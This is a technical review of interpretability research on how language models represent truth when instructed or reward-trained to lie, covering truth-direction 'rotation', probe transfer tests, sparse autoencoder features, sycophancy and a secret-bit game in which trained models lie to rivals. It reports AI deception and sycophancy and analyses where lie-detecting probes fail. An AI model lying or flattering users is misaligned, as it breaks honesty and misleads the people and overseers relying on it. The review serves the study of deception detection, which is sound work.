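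At layers 8 to 9 of Llama-2-7b-chat, the honest and lying runs form two distinct clusters. True and false statements separate within both clusters at layers 13 to 14. The truth directions of the two clusters are parallel at around layer 13 and opposite by around layer 19. The post calls these changes the three stages of lying and calls the last one rotation, but notes that the layers may instead project the lying activations into a different subspace.

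The post concludes that the model first computes the correct answer, even when instructed to lie, and then inverts it. The parallel directions at layer 13 support this. If the instruction had changed which statements the model represented as true, the directions should have been opposite as soon as the truth became visible. But true and false statements separate at layers 13 to 14, and the directions begin to turn somewhere in layers 13 to 15, so the truth is visible and not yet reversed for only a layer or two.

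The evidence for the first two stages consists of distances between activations. For the first, Wannan Yang and Buzsáki measured the distance between the honest and lying activations for the same statement, and it rose suddenly at around layer 8. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so its vectors tend to get longer with depth, which can increase the distance between them even if the angle stays the same. A sudden jump is harder to explain this way than a steady climb, but dividing by the typical distance between two statements in the same condition would be safer.

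In the second stage, the distance between the average activations for true and false statements was larger in the honest condition than in the lying one, although the plots showed similarly clean clusters in both. The post warns that this distance may reflect how spread out the activations are more than how well true and false statements separate.

Wannan Yang and Buzsáki then compared 15 chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families. (The workshop paper counts 20.) Models of every size went through the first two stages, but the third varied:

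| Model | Truth directions in the last layers | Behaviour under the lying instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70b, Yi-1.5-34b-chat, Gemma-2-27b | Opposite | Lied |
| Qwen-14b-chat | Turned part of the way | Lied most of the time |
| Qwen-1.8b-chat | Almost parallel | Never lied |

The post suggests that one could predict whether a model is able to lie from the angle between these directions, without looking at its output. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model computes its next token only from the last layer's activation at the last position, so that activation has to carry the answer. A model that ignores the instruction gives the same answers in both conditions, so its truth directions should end up nearly parallel, whatever happened in earlier layers.

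Qwen-1.8b-chat is more useful as a control. It received the same lying instruction but did not lie, and its truth directions did not rotate, even though its runs with honest and lying prompts formed separate clusters. A lying prompt is therefore not enough to rotate them if no lie follows. The model may still be large enough to lie, since the post tested only one prompt and the workshop paper reports inducing lies in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters.

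### Rotation under 156 lying prompts

Zhuonan Yang and colleagues tested whether the turn depends on the wording of the instruction. Wannan Yang is a co-author, so the team is not fully independent of the earlier one. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept one honest prompt fixed while trying 156 lying prompts, such as "Give answers that oppose what is true." They used PCA only for illustration and computed all cosines in the full residual stream.

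True and false statements again became linearly separable in both conditions, with roughly parallel truth directions, and the lying direction then turned away from the honest one over the middle and later layers. The cosine between the two directions began to drop below 1 at around layer 9. Results from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which followed the lying instruction less reliably, were noisier.

Yang and colleagues score each prompt by the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. The score runs from 0 for no rotation to 2 for a complete reversal, and lying prompts averaged 1.447. If the cosine started at 1, a drop of that average size would take it to about −0.45, which is an angle of 117 degrees, well past perpendicular (90 degrees) but well short of opposite (180 degrees).

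A largest-drop score is biased upwards because it is the maximum over 256 pairs of layers (16 early ones times 16 late ones). If the true cosine were the same at every layer, and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest drop would still average about 0.35. Errors in neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the real bias might be smaller, but it would not be zero.

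*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shows how picking the best layer can inflate a truth direction's score. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction at the best layer separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.938. With shuffled truth labels, picking the best layer still gave an average AUC of 0.588, above the 0.5 expected by chance. The signal was real, but using 0.5 as the baseline would overestimate it.

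### Sycophancy and hallucination

Yang and colleagues tested whether the rotation also appears in sycophancy and hallucination. For sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, they instructed the model to agree with a user who then gave a wrong opinion about the statement. For hallucination, they kept the honest instruction and compared questions the model reliably got right with questions it reliably got wrong. They report rotation for sycophancy but not for hallucination.

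They also tested each score against 10,000 random shuffles of the truth labels. The p-value is the share of shuffles that scored at least as high as the real labels.

| Task | Number of prompts | Average score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The lying result holds up well, but the other two go against the paper's conclusions. The sycophancy score of 1.162 is unremarkable because most shuffles of the labels produced higher scores. The hallucination score is smaller but clearly higher than the scores from its own shuffled labels. The shuffled baseline evidently differs greatly between tasks, so comparing raw scores across tasks means little.

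Meaningless labels surprisingly score above 1, possibly because a random shuffle rarely splits the true statements evenly. If slightly more of them end up with the label "true", the shuffled truth direction contains a small component of the real one, which rotates when the real one does. In that case the test is too strict, and the truth direction may well rotate under sycophancy.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared a direction for lying with one for sycophancy in the late layers of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the cosine was 0.437, but 5% of the shuffles exceeded 0.38, so large cosines can arise by chance. The real cosine exceeded this 5% threshold in all six models, by 0.06 to 0.24. The two behaviours probably share part of their geometry, though the margin in Llama is small.

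In the sycophancy task, the user's opinion is always wrong, so the prompt contains the word "True" when the statement is false and "False" when it is true. Any trace of that word at the last token would push the truth direction towards reversing, even if the model was not going to agree with the user.

In the hallucination task, true and false statements separated less cleanly when the model did not know the answer, and formed curved shapes in the later layers. Yang and colleagues argue that a liar transforms a fact it knows, while a hallucinating model has no stable fact to transform. This is plausible, but the cosine is weak evidence for it. The known and unknown questions differ, so their truth directions would differ somewhat even if the model processed both the same way. A model that reliably gets a question wrong also gives the opposite of the true answer, as a liar does, so if late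 layers mostly encoded the answer the model was about to give, the late cosine should be negative here too. The score can't show whether it is, because a fall from 0.9 to 0 and a fall from 0 to −0.9 both count as 0.9.

Failed lies, where the prompt asked for a lie but the model told the truth, raise a similar problem. They scored 1.030, compared with 1.448 for successful lies. This is weak evidence that the instruction alone causes a partial rotation, because the score comes from only six prompts and shuffled labels can produce scores of this size, at least in the sycophancy task.

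### The paths of single answers

A truth direction is an average over many statements, so it can't show what happens in any one run. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposed tracing how an input diverts a model from a truthful trajectory to a deceptive one. Yang and colleagues do this for individual trials. At every layer, they record the activation's position along three directions: from false to true statements, from honest to lying prompts, and from failed to successful lies.

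The paths of an honest answer, a successful lie and a failed lie about a single statement, such as "A group of lions is called a pride", start close together and separate from around layer 9. The cosine between the average truth directions starts to drop at the same layer.

They then trained a classifier to identify the three kinds of trial from the whole path. It was right 90% of the time on new statements and 77% of the time when the system prompts were also new, compared with 33% for guessing. Part of this task is easy because the prompt reveals whether the model should lie. If the three kinds were equally common, a classifier that recognized the instruction perfectly but guessed whether the lie succeeded would score 67%. Under the same assumptions, 90% overall means telling successful lies from failed ones with 85% accuracy, and 77% means about 65%, where chance is 50%.

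So the paths contain information about what the model will do, beyond what the prompt asked for, but much less on unfamiliar prompts than the headline number suggests. Because the classifier also uses the last layers, where the model has settled on its answer, its accuracy doesn't show how early one could predict a lie. Running it on only the first 10 layers, then the first 11, and so on would show this.

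### Sparse features and the instruction to deceive

A single entry of the residual stream often helps represent several unrelated things, so a change in it is hard to interpret. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to get around this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a long learned list. It learns to reproduce the activation as closely as possible while giving nearly all the directions a weight of zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has about 128,000 directions per layer, while the residual stream has 4,096 entries. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one stands for a single recognizable thing.

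Long and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct prompts that demanded honesty, prompts that demanded deception, and neutral prompts that mentioned neither. At each layer, they averaged every feature's weight over all the statements. They then compared the averages between prompts by cosine, straight-line distance, and overlap, which is the share of features active under either prompt that are active under both.

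For statements about cities, the honest and deceptive averages in Llama separated sharply at layers 10 to 15, and the gap was widest at layer 16. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, it was widest at layer 21, so the gap peaked halfway through both models. The neutral prompt hardly differed from the honest one at any layer, with a cosine above 0.95 and an overlap above 0.80. Dropping the request for honesty therefore has little effect, but the neutral prompt doesn't test other instructions that would change the answer.

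With PCA, true and false city statements formed clusters that began to split at layer 8 and were almost completely separate by layer 14. On two more varied collections of statements, CommonClaim and CounterFact, the clusters overlapped at every layer, although the feature shifts still appeared. Long and colleagues explain that PCA keeps only the directions of greatest overall variation, which in varied sentences mostly concern vocabulary and grammar.

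Differences in knowledge may also have contributed. Under the honest prompt, Llama was right on 97% of the simple affirmative statements but only 77% of CommonClaim. Under the deceptive prompt, it still told the truth on about 10% of the simple statements and 30% of CommonClaim. A plot of CommonClaim therefore mixes lies with honest mistakes and with true answers given under the deceptive prompt, so its clusters should be messier whatever the method.

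A more important limitation is that the feature averages pool true and false statements. With equal numbers of each, the effects of the statement's truth and of the coming answer largely cancel out, leaving the effect of the instruction. (The cancellation isn't exact, because the features' responses aren't strictly linear.) The shift at layers 10 to 16 is therefore more like the first stage in Llama-2-7b-chat, where the two instructions separate, than like the rotation. A model could produce this shift without reversing anything, although Long and colleagues describe it as a reorientation of truth and lie.

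Long and colleagues also looked for the individual features that changed most. One at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, and one at layer 32 almost only under the deceptive prompt. They call this a flip, but each layer has its own autoencoder with its own list of features, so these are two different features. Picking the most changed of 128,000 features is also bound to turn up some with a large gap between the prompts. The Llama autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before it was trained to follow instructions, so they may poorly represent an instruction to deceive.

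### The order of events

| Event | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and lying runs separate | Layers 8–9 | About layer 9 (single paths); layers 10–16 (average features) |
| True and false statements separate | Layers 13–14 | Layers 8–14 (PCA, city statements) |
| Truth directions begin to turn | Layers 13–15 | About layer 9 |

Differences of a single layer aren't meaningful, because Yang and colleagues number the layers from 0 and Long and colleagues from 1. The studies agree fairly well on the first event, in which the instruction's effect becomes clear a little over a quarter of the way through the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, that effect grows until about halfway.

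They seem to disagree in the last row, by about five layers. Some of this may be a real difference between the models, but the criterion for onset probably matters more. Yang and colleagues date the onset to the layer where the cosine first drops below 1. Both conditions contain the same statements, and their activations are almost identical in the earliest layers, so the cosine there is close to 1 whether or not the model has worked out which statements are true. The cosine falls once the instruction begins to affect the activations. Layer 9 may therefore be where the instruction takes effect, and there may not be a truth direction there yet.

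Long and colleagues' results on the same model fit this reading. They trained probes at each layer to predict the answer the prompt called for, and tested them on topics left out of training. At layer 9, the better of their two methods was right 59% of the time under the honest prompt and 58% under the deceptive one. By layer 14 it reached 78% and 79%. If true and false statements are barely distinguishable at layer 9, a turn that starts there can't yet do much to reverse the distinction between them.

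Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt, and the honest and deceptive scores rise over the same layers. In the lying condition, a probe can predict the prescribed answer equally well from a signal for that answer or from a signal for the truth with the labels swapped, so equal scores don't show which signal it uses. The scores therefore don't establish that lying takes no extra computation. Nor do they establish, as Long and colleagues infer, that the factual signal survives and the model only changes its choice of token later.

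In an easier test, probes can separate true statements from false ones at much earlier layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at the full stop of sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", with no instruction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on these sentences from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, they got almost every negated sentence wrong, classifying "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A probe that detects whether the city and the country go together would produce this pattern. From the middle layers on, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

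Within a single model, the layer where a probe can first detect truth ranges from 4 to 14, depending on what the probe has to generalize to. This affects how strongly we can claim that the model represents the truth before reversing it. At layer 4, the model has linked Paris with France, but it may not have computed whether a statement is true.

### Is anything rotating?

The word "rotation" suggests that some layer takes the truth direction and turns it. The same measurements can come about without any such operation.

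A truth direction combines a truth part **T** and an answer part **A** (2**v** and 2**w** in the earlier notation). It is **T** + **A** in the honest condition and **T** − **A** in the lying one. If the two parts are perpendicular, with lengths *t* and *a*, the cosine between the truth directions is again

(*t*² − *a*²) / (*t*² + *a*²)

Now suppose that **T** is the same at every layer, with a length of 1, and that **A** also keeps its direction but grows by 0.5 per layer from layer 13 onwards. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic:

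| Layer | Length of **T** | Length of **A** | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0° |
| 14 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 53° |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90° |
| 16 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.38 | 113° |
| 17 | 1 | 2 | −0.6 | 127° |
| 18 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.72 | 136° |
| 19 | 1 | 3 | −0.8 | 143° |

A plot of these cosines would look much like the third stage in Llama-2-7b-chat, although the truth signal never moves or fades. Only the information about the answer builds up, as it must at the position where the model is about to reply. The honest and lying truth directions move away from **T** by equal amounts, on opposite sides, but only the lying one appears to turn because the honest one is the reference. On this account, the average score of 1.447 for lying prompts requires an answer part about 1.6 times as long as the truth part.

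Poulis and colleagues found a close parallel that doesn't involve lying. They split the truth directions for plain and negated sentences into a general part, which is the same for both, and a polarity part, which reverses when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the polarity part explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general part about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in the middle layers the general part explained more. Treating these shares as squared lengths gives a cosine between the plain and negated truth directions of about −0.6 at layer 7, zero at layer 12 and positive values after that. The directions go from largely opposed to aligned because the polarity part shrinks while the general part grows.

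The components **T** and **A** need not be perpendicular. If they lay along the same line, the cosine would jump from 1 to −1 when *a* overtook *t*, and true and false statements would then become indistinguishable in the lying runs. Neither happens in the published results, where the directions turn gradually over several layers. The truth and the coming answer must therefore lie along at least partly different directions.

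In Llama-2-7b-chat, true and false statements were further apart in the honest condition than in the lying one. If **T** and **A** were exactly perpendicular, **T** + **A** and **T** − **A** would have the same length, and the two distances would be equal. **T** and **A** therefore overlap somewhat in this model.

The answer part is not necessarily the next word. Llama-2-7b-chat often put filler such as "wink wink" before its lies, so in those trials the next token was neither "True" nor "False". The answer also doesn't have to concern truth, since Yang and colleagues found a similar turn when a model had to report left and right from another person's viewpoint.

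The cosine depends only on the ratio of *a* to *t*, so it can't show whether the answer signal grew or the truth signal faded, but the lengths themselves can. Half the sum of the two truth directions is **T**, and half their difference is **A**. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses the same sum and difference to separate truth from negation. If the lying direction turned by 117 degrees while the honest one stayed fixed and both kept their length, **T** would shrink to about half its original length. A complete reversal would reduce it to zero. If the answer signal merely grew, the length of **T** wouldn't change. Anyone with the activations behind the published cosines could plot both lengths at each layer, provided they scaled them by the overall size of the activations.

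## What happens when a probe trained on honest answers is tested on lies?

A transfer test takes a truth probe trained on honest runs and applies it, unchanged, to lying runs. High accuracy means the model encodes truth the same way in both conditions at that layer, and accuracy near 0% means the encoding has reversed. Accuracy near 50% could result from unrelated encodings, a shifted threshold, or equally strong signals for the truth and the answer the model is about to give. When half of the test statements are true, a shifted threshold alone can't push accuracy below 50%, so a score of 10% requires some kind of reversal.

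### A probe on every attention head

The probing half of *Localizing Lying in Llama* set the pattern for this kind of test. Campbell and colleagues used two honest and eight lying system prompts with Llama-2-70b-chat. One honest prompt was Llama 2's standard one, which asks for a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. The lying prompts ranged from a single sentence asking for inaccurate answers to a paragraph describing a deceitful AI that always gives the opposite of the correct answer. On the filtered statements about scientific facts, the model was right 96% of the time under the standard prompt and 4% under the paragraph-long lying prompt.

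Campbell and colleagues probed the attention heads instead of the residual stream. Llama-2-70b-chat has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so one probe per head makes 5,120 probes. Each probe's input was the 128 numbers that a head produces at the last token, before the model converts them into a vector and adds it to the stream. The researchers trained one set of probes on honest runs and another on lying runs, and tested each set on both. In both conditions, the label was whether the statement was true.

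In the early-middle layers, a fair number of the probes transferred well to lies, the best with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many did far worse than chance, with accuracy as low as 10%. For a given head, the weights of the probe trained on honest answers and the probe trained on lies pointed in similar directions in the earlier layers and in nearly opposite directions in the later ones.

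Luck alone doesn't explain these percentages, even though they are the extremes among 5,120 probes. If every probe were guessing on 100 statements, the best would get about 68% right and the worst about 32%.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the lying model first estimates whether the statement is true, then negates this estimate at around layers 19 to 23. When they copied attention outputs from honest runs into lying runs, copying at these same layers had the largest effect.

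The high scores before layer 23 are good evidence for the first half of this account because they show that some heads represented the truth in the same way when the model was about to lie as when it was about to answer honestly. The parallel truth directions at layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-chat support it for the same reason.

The second half is less well supported. A head at layer 15 and a head at layer 30 are different components, so no single probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. The results show that the output of some earlier heads tracks the truth, while the output of many later heads tracks the answer the model is about to give. As with the apparent rotation in the residual stream, the later heads may be adding information about the answer without negating anything.

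The difference between probing attention heads and probing the residual stream may also help explain why the reversal appears at different depths. It appears less than a third of the way through Llama-2-70b-chat when heads are probed, whereas the truth directions in the residual stream of Llama-2-7b-chat become opposite only around layer 19 of 32. A probe on a head can detect a reversed signal as soon as that head writes it, but in the stream the signal must first outweigh what earlier layers have written about the truth. The models also differ in size, so this could be only part of the explanation.

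The transfer results come from one model and one of the six topics, and nobody has published the same head-by-head test on a range of models.

### The forerunner: misleading examples

Campbell and colleagues compared their reversal to an earlier finding about models that imitate mistakes. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples of a task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, followed by a new case to label. The example labels were all right in one condition and all wrong in a consistent way in another, so a model that continued the wrong pattern would answer incorrectly without being told to lie.

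They used the logit lens and trained no probes. The logit lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's own final step to it, skipping the remaining layers. This gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

The accuracy of this early answer at first rose with depth, whether the examples were right or wrong. At what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, the two accuracies diverged, and accuracy with wrong examples began to fall. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. Stopping early therefore improved accuracy when the examples were wrong. GPT-J averaged 37% over 14 datasets when it ran in full, and 48% when Halawi and colleagues zeroed out the layers after layer 16.

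In Llama-2-7B the split came at layers 13 to 17. The chat version's truth directions turn in nearly the same layers when it is instructed to lie. The layer range is more believable because such different methods agree on it, but their agreement also suggests that the turn has little to do with lying in particular. The logit lens can't show whether a model still represents the truth after the split, because it shows only the answer the model is heading towards.

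### Separate probes for each condition

Long and colleagues did not test transfer. They trained probes separately for each prompt to predict the prescribed answer. Under every prompt, the probes improved steeply until about layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Long and colleagues call these layers peaks, but their full results for Llama look more like a plateau, with the best score at layer 15 under the deceptive prompt and layer 17 under the honest one.

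High accuracy in both conditions can't locate a split between them, because a probe trained on lying runs can predict the prescribed answer by reading the truth and swapping the labels. In the ideal case, where the signals are clean and nothing shifts the threshold, the scores would be:

| What the layer encodes | Separate probes, honest and lying | Honest-trained probe on lying runs, scored against the truth | The same probe, scored against the prescribed answer |
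|---|---|---|---|
| Only the truth | 100% and 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Only the coming answer | 100% and 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both, in different directions | 100% and 100% | Depends on their relative strength | 100% minus the previous score |

Long and colleagues measured the scores in the second column, which are the same in every row. A model could completely reverse how it encodes truth at layer 14 without changing these scores.

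Long and colleagues nevertheless infer that deception changes the choice of token late in the model. They argue that a single plane in the middle layers separates "True" from "False" answers under all three prompts, so the factual signal must survive and later layers must switch the output. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt, so they found three planes and did not show that any one of them works under the other prompts. Even if one plane did predict the prescribed answer under both honest and deceptive prompts, the model would already have combined the truth with the instruction by that layer, which would be evidence for an early reversal.

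The timing in Llama-2-70b-chat also fits poorly with a late switch. Campbell and colleagues measured how much each layer's attention output directly favoured the correct answer token over the incorrect one. Layers before 40 contributed almost nothing, and most of the contribution came from layers 45 to 75. The reversal at around layer 23 therefore came well before attention began to contribute directly to the choice of answer. This is a different model, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can't prove how the change happens. But a transfer test on the activations they already had would have been more informative than the comparison they made.

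The data do show one difference between the conditions. In Gemma, the accuracy of the better of the two probe types fell from 87% at layer 24 to 75% at layer 32 under the deceptive prompt, but stayed at about 85% under the honest one. This may simply be because Gemma often failed to lie. It still told the truth on 16% of simple affirmative statements and 44% of negated ones. If its later layers increasingly encode the answer it will actually give, a probe for the answer it was supposed to give will make more mistakes.

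### The word "not"

A probe's output can reverse even when nobody is lying, as Poulis and colleagues found on sentences containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had already explained such failures in *Truth is Universal* (2024) by showing that the direction separating true from false statements differs between affirmative and negated statements. They introduced the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions that Poulis and colleagues later measured at every layer. The truth direction is proportional to **g** + **q** for affirmative statements and **g** − **q** for negated ones, where **g** is the general direction and **q** the polarity-sensitive one.

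This has the same form as the honest and lying truth directions, except that polarity replaces the instruction. A probe trained on affirmative statements will do worse than chance on negated ones wherever **q** is longer than **g**, so below-chance transfer doesn't by itself indicate deception.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in Llama and Gemma models and used them to build a lie detector. The detector learns both directions from simple statements but is meant to rely on the general one. In 52 scenarios where Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced its own lies, the detector was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. It judged replies the model had already written, whereas Campbell and colleagues' probes read the activations just before the answer. A model can represent its finished lie as false even if the signal for "True"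 and "False" was reversed when it chose the lie.

A reader asked whether the general direction is a basic feature of the model or a mixture of several others. An author replied that they couldn't rule out a mixture, because nobody can test every kind of text.

Later work suggests that the two-direction picture is less universal than it seemed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B but beat chance on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, although they set a low bar by counting any AUC above 0.5 as a success.

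They also tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that the general and polarity-sensitive directions (**g** and **q**) explain about equal shares of the variance in the instruction-tuned version. When **g** and **q** are equally long, transfer should be near chance, so success on four topics out of six is roughly what we would expect. A few layers later, transfer to negated statements works well. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage, as the model goes from matching cities with countries to judging whole sentences. Capability may still matter, but one would have to compare the models at every layer to separate its effect from the choice of layer.

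### When transfer fails

A truth probe may also fail because the prompt has changed in a way unrelated to honesty. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the truth directions for the two formats were almost perpendicular. Probes trained on the bare statements lost much of their accuracy on the questions, though only at certain layers. Differently worded questions gave similar directions, so the main difference seems to be whether the prompt asks for a judgement. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on bare factual statements can also perform poorly in chats. Campbell and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a judgement in both conditions.

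A probe can fail to transfer between honest answers and lies even when the model has a code for truth common to both. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world or events in fiction, worked well on the other kinds but scored an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. A shared direction therefore existed, but training on one dataset didn't single it out from the other directions that worked on that dataset.

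Another of their datasets shows how much a below-chance score depends on the labels. The prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since a user would then expect false statements, Ying and colleagues counted the true ones as lies. A probe trained on these reversed labels scored 0.28 on ordinary statements. Measured against plain truth, the same direction would score 0.72, so the model's code for truth had largely kept its sign.

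Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary cosine between two probes' weights is a mediocre guide to transfer. It explained 56% of the variation in transfer scores, while a modified version explained 98%. For probe weights **a** and **b**, the modified cosine is

**a**ᵀ**Σb** / √(**a**ᵀ**Σa** · **b**ᵀ**Σb**)

where **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test data. It ignores differences between the weights in directions where the activations hardly vary, and there are thousands of these in a residual stream with 8,192 entries. The 98% is less surprising than it sounds, because one of the two probes was trained on the test domain and separates it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate with it must do well too.

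A cosine near zero between honest and lying probes is therefore weak evidence that their codes are unrelated. The nearly opposite weights in Llama-2-70b-chat are more convincing, because irrelevant differences usually move a cosine towards zero, not −1.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers rather than prompting for them. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, so that the model answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". For example, when the prompt contained "Bob", the model accepted a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high.

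This is a cleaner transfer test in one respect, because Bob is sometimes right, while an instructed liar reverses every answer. The truth and the model's answer are therefore not exact opposites in Bob's contexts. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's contexts and tested them on Bob's. In one analysis, they kept only the questions where Alice and Bob disagree, so an AUC of 1 means that the probe's scores track the truth, and 0 means that they track Bob's answers.

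In the middle layers, the probes' predictions usually matched the truth. In later layers they became less predictable, and some matched Bob's answers instead. Mallen and colleagues compared the results with a floor, based on probes trained to predict Bob's answers, and a ceiling, based on probes for the truth in Alice's contexts. Their best method recovered 89% of the gap between the two. When they trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it still recovered 75%.

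They chose the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over chance in Alice's contexts is at least 95% of its maximum. This rule needs no data from Bob, so it avoids the bias of picking whichever layer transfers best.

The later layers still encoded the truth. A probe trained on the correct answers in Bob's contexts reached an AUC of 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice. Jayabahu found a similar pattern in models that had learned to deceive a rival. Probes trained on honest answers worked perfectly on lies at earlier layers, but their predictions were reversed at later ones. Probes trained on both kinds of answer could still identify the truth at those later layers. These results favour the view that models keep the truth and add information about the answer, over the view that they negate the truth.

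Giving Bob's mistaken answer is not quite lying, though, because several of the datasets ask what Bob thinks. If the question is whether Bob thinks a city is the capital of its region, a model that reports his mistaken opinion has answered correctly. Keeping its own knowledge separate from Bob's would help it do this, and a model told to lie might not process the question in the same way.

Mallen and colleagues also point out that the labels in Alice's contexts match both the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give, so only the results in Bob's contexts show which of the two the probe has learned.

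## Is the probe reading the truth or the answer the model is about to give?

In honest runs, the true answer and the answer the model is about to give always agree. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and used the secret-bit game to study how it affects transfer tests. This matters because researchers may take a truth probe's worse-than-chance performance on lies as a sign that the model has hidden or discarded the truth. Jayabahu cites two recent studies of deception probes with below-chance AUCs, 0.376 and 0.374, but does not claim that aliasing explains them.

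### Two scores that add up to one

Jayabahu reports the AUC, the chance that a true case scores higher than a false one, as AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of true cases a probe catches against the share of false cases it wrongly flags, as its threshold changes.

*Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, a guide for clinicians, attributes an area under the ROC curve below 0.5 to a wrong setting, such as telling the software that high readings indicate a disease when low readings do. If a truth probe works on honest runs, its setting is right for those runs, so something else must explain why its scores reverse on lying runs.

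Suppose that such a probe scores four lying trials. It gives 0.2 and 0.4 to the two whose true answer is 1, and 0.3 and 0.9 to the two whose true answer is 0. There are four ways to pair a 1 with a 0, and the 1 scores higher in only one of them (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUC for the truth is 0.25. The prescribed answers are the opposites of the true ones, so the probe ranks the other three pairs correctly for the prescribed answer, and that AUC is 0.75.

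The general proof takes two lines. Let *s*₁ be the probe's score on a random lying trial where the true answer is 1, and *s*₀ its score on one where the true answer is 0. Leaving ties aside (they count as half),

AUC for the truth = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀)

AUC for the prescribed answer = P(*s*₀ > *s*₁) = 1 − P(*s*₁ > *s*₀)

A truth probe and an answer probe trained on honest trials get identical labels, so they are the same classifier. On lies the labels are opposite, so a score of 0.1 as a truth probe is a score of 0.9 as an answer probe. Jayabahu checked that the two scores add up to 1 at 751 combinations of model and layer, and they did, to within rounding error. This tests only the code, since the scores must add up to 1 by definition.

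The proof doesn't determine which of the two the probe has learned. Many directions can fit honest data. When Mallen and colleagues drew ten million probes with random weights, directions that followed the truth in Bob's contexts and directions that followed his answers were both fairly common.

### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

In the main version of the game, the prompt sets an "access flag" to 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag. The user also gives a letter code for the reply, such as L for 0 and K for 1, which changes on each trial. The model should give an ally the flag's true value and a rival the other value.

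Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game by reinforcement learning. The model gained 1 point for a true answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. With a rival, it gained 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a true one. With equal numbers of allies and rivals, a model that always tells the truth averages −0.5, one that always lies averages 0.25, and one that lies only to rivals averages 1.25. After each of three separate training runs, the model lied to rivals on every trial tested and answered allies truthfully at least 99.8% of the time.

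Jayabahu then trained probes to read the secret bit from the residual stream at the last position before the answer. One set of probes saw only ally trials, and another saw both kinds, with the true bit as the label throughout. All of them faced the same rival trials, about 150 per model, which neither set had seen. The table gives AUCs for the true bit at the final layer:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-trained probe | Probe trained on both |
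|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie to rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, one fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, one fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

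The other probe shows that a linear classifier could still recover the truth from the same activations, so the ally-trained score of 0.006 does not mean that training had erased or inverted Gemma's record of it.

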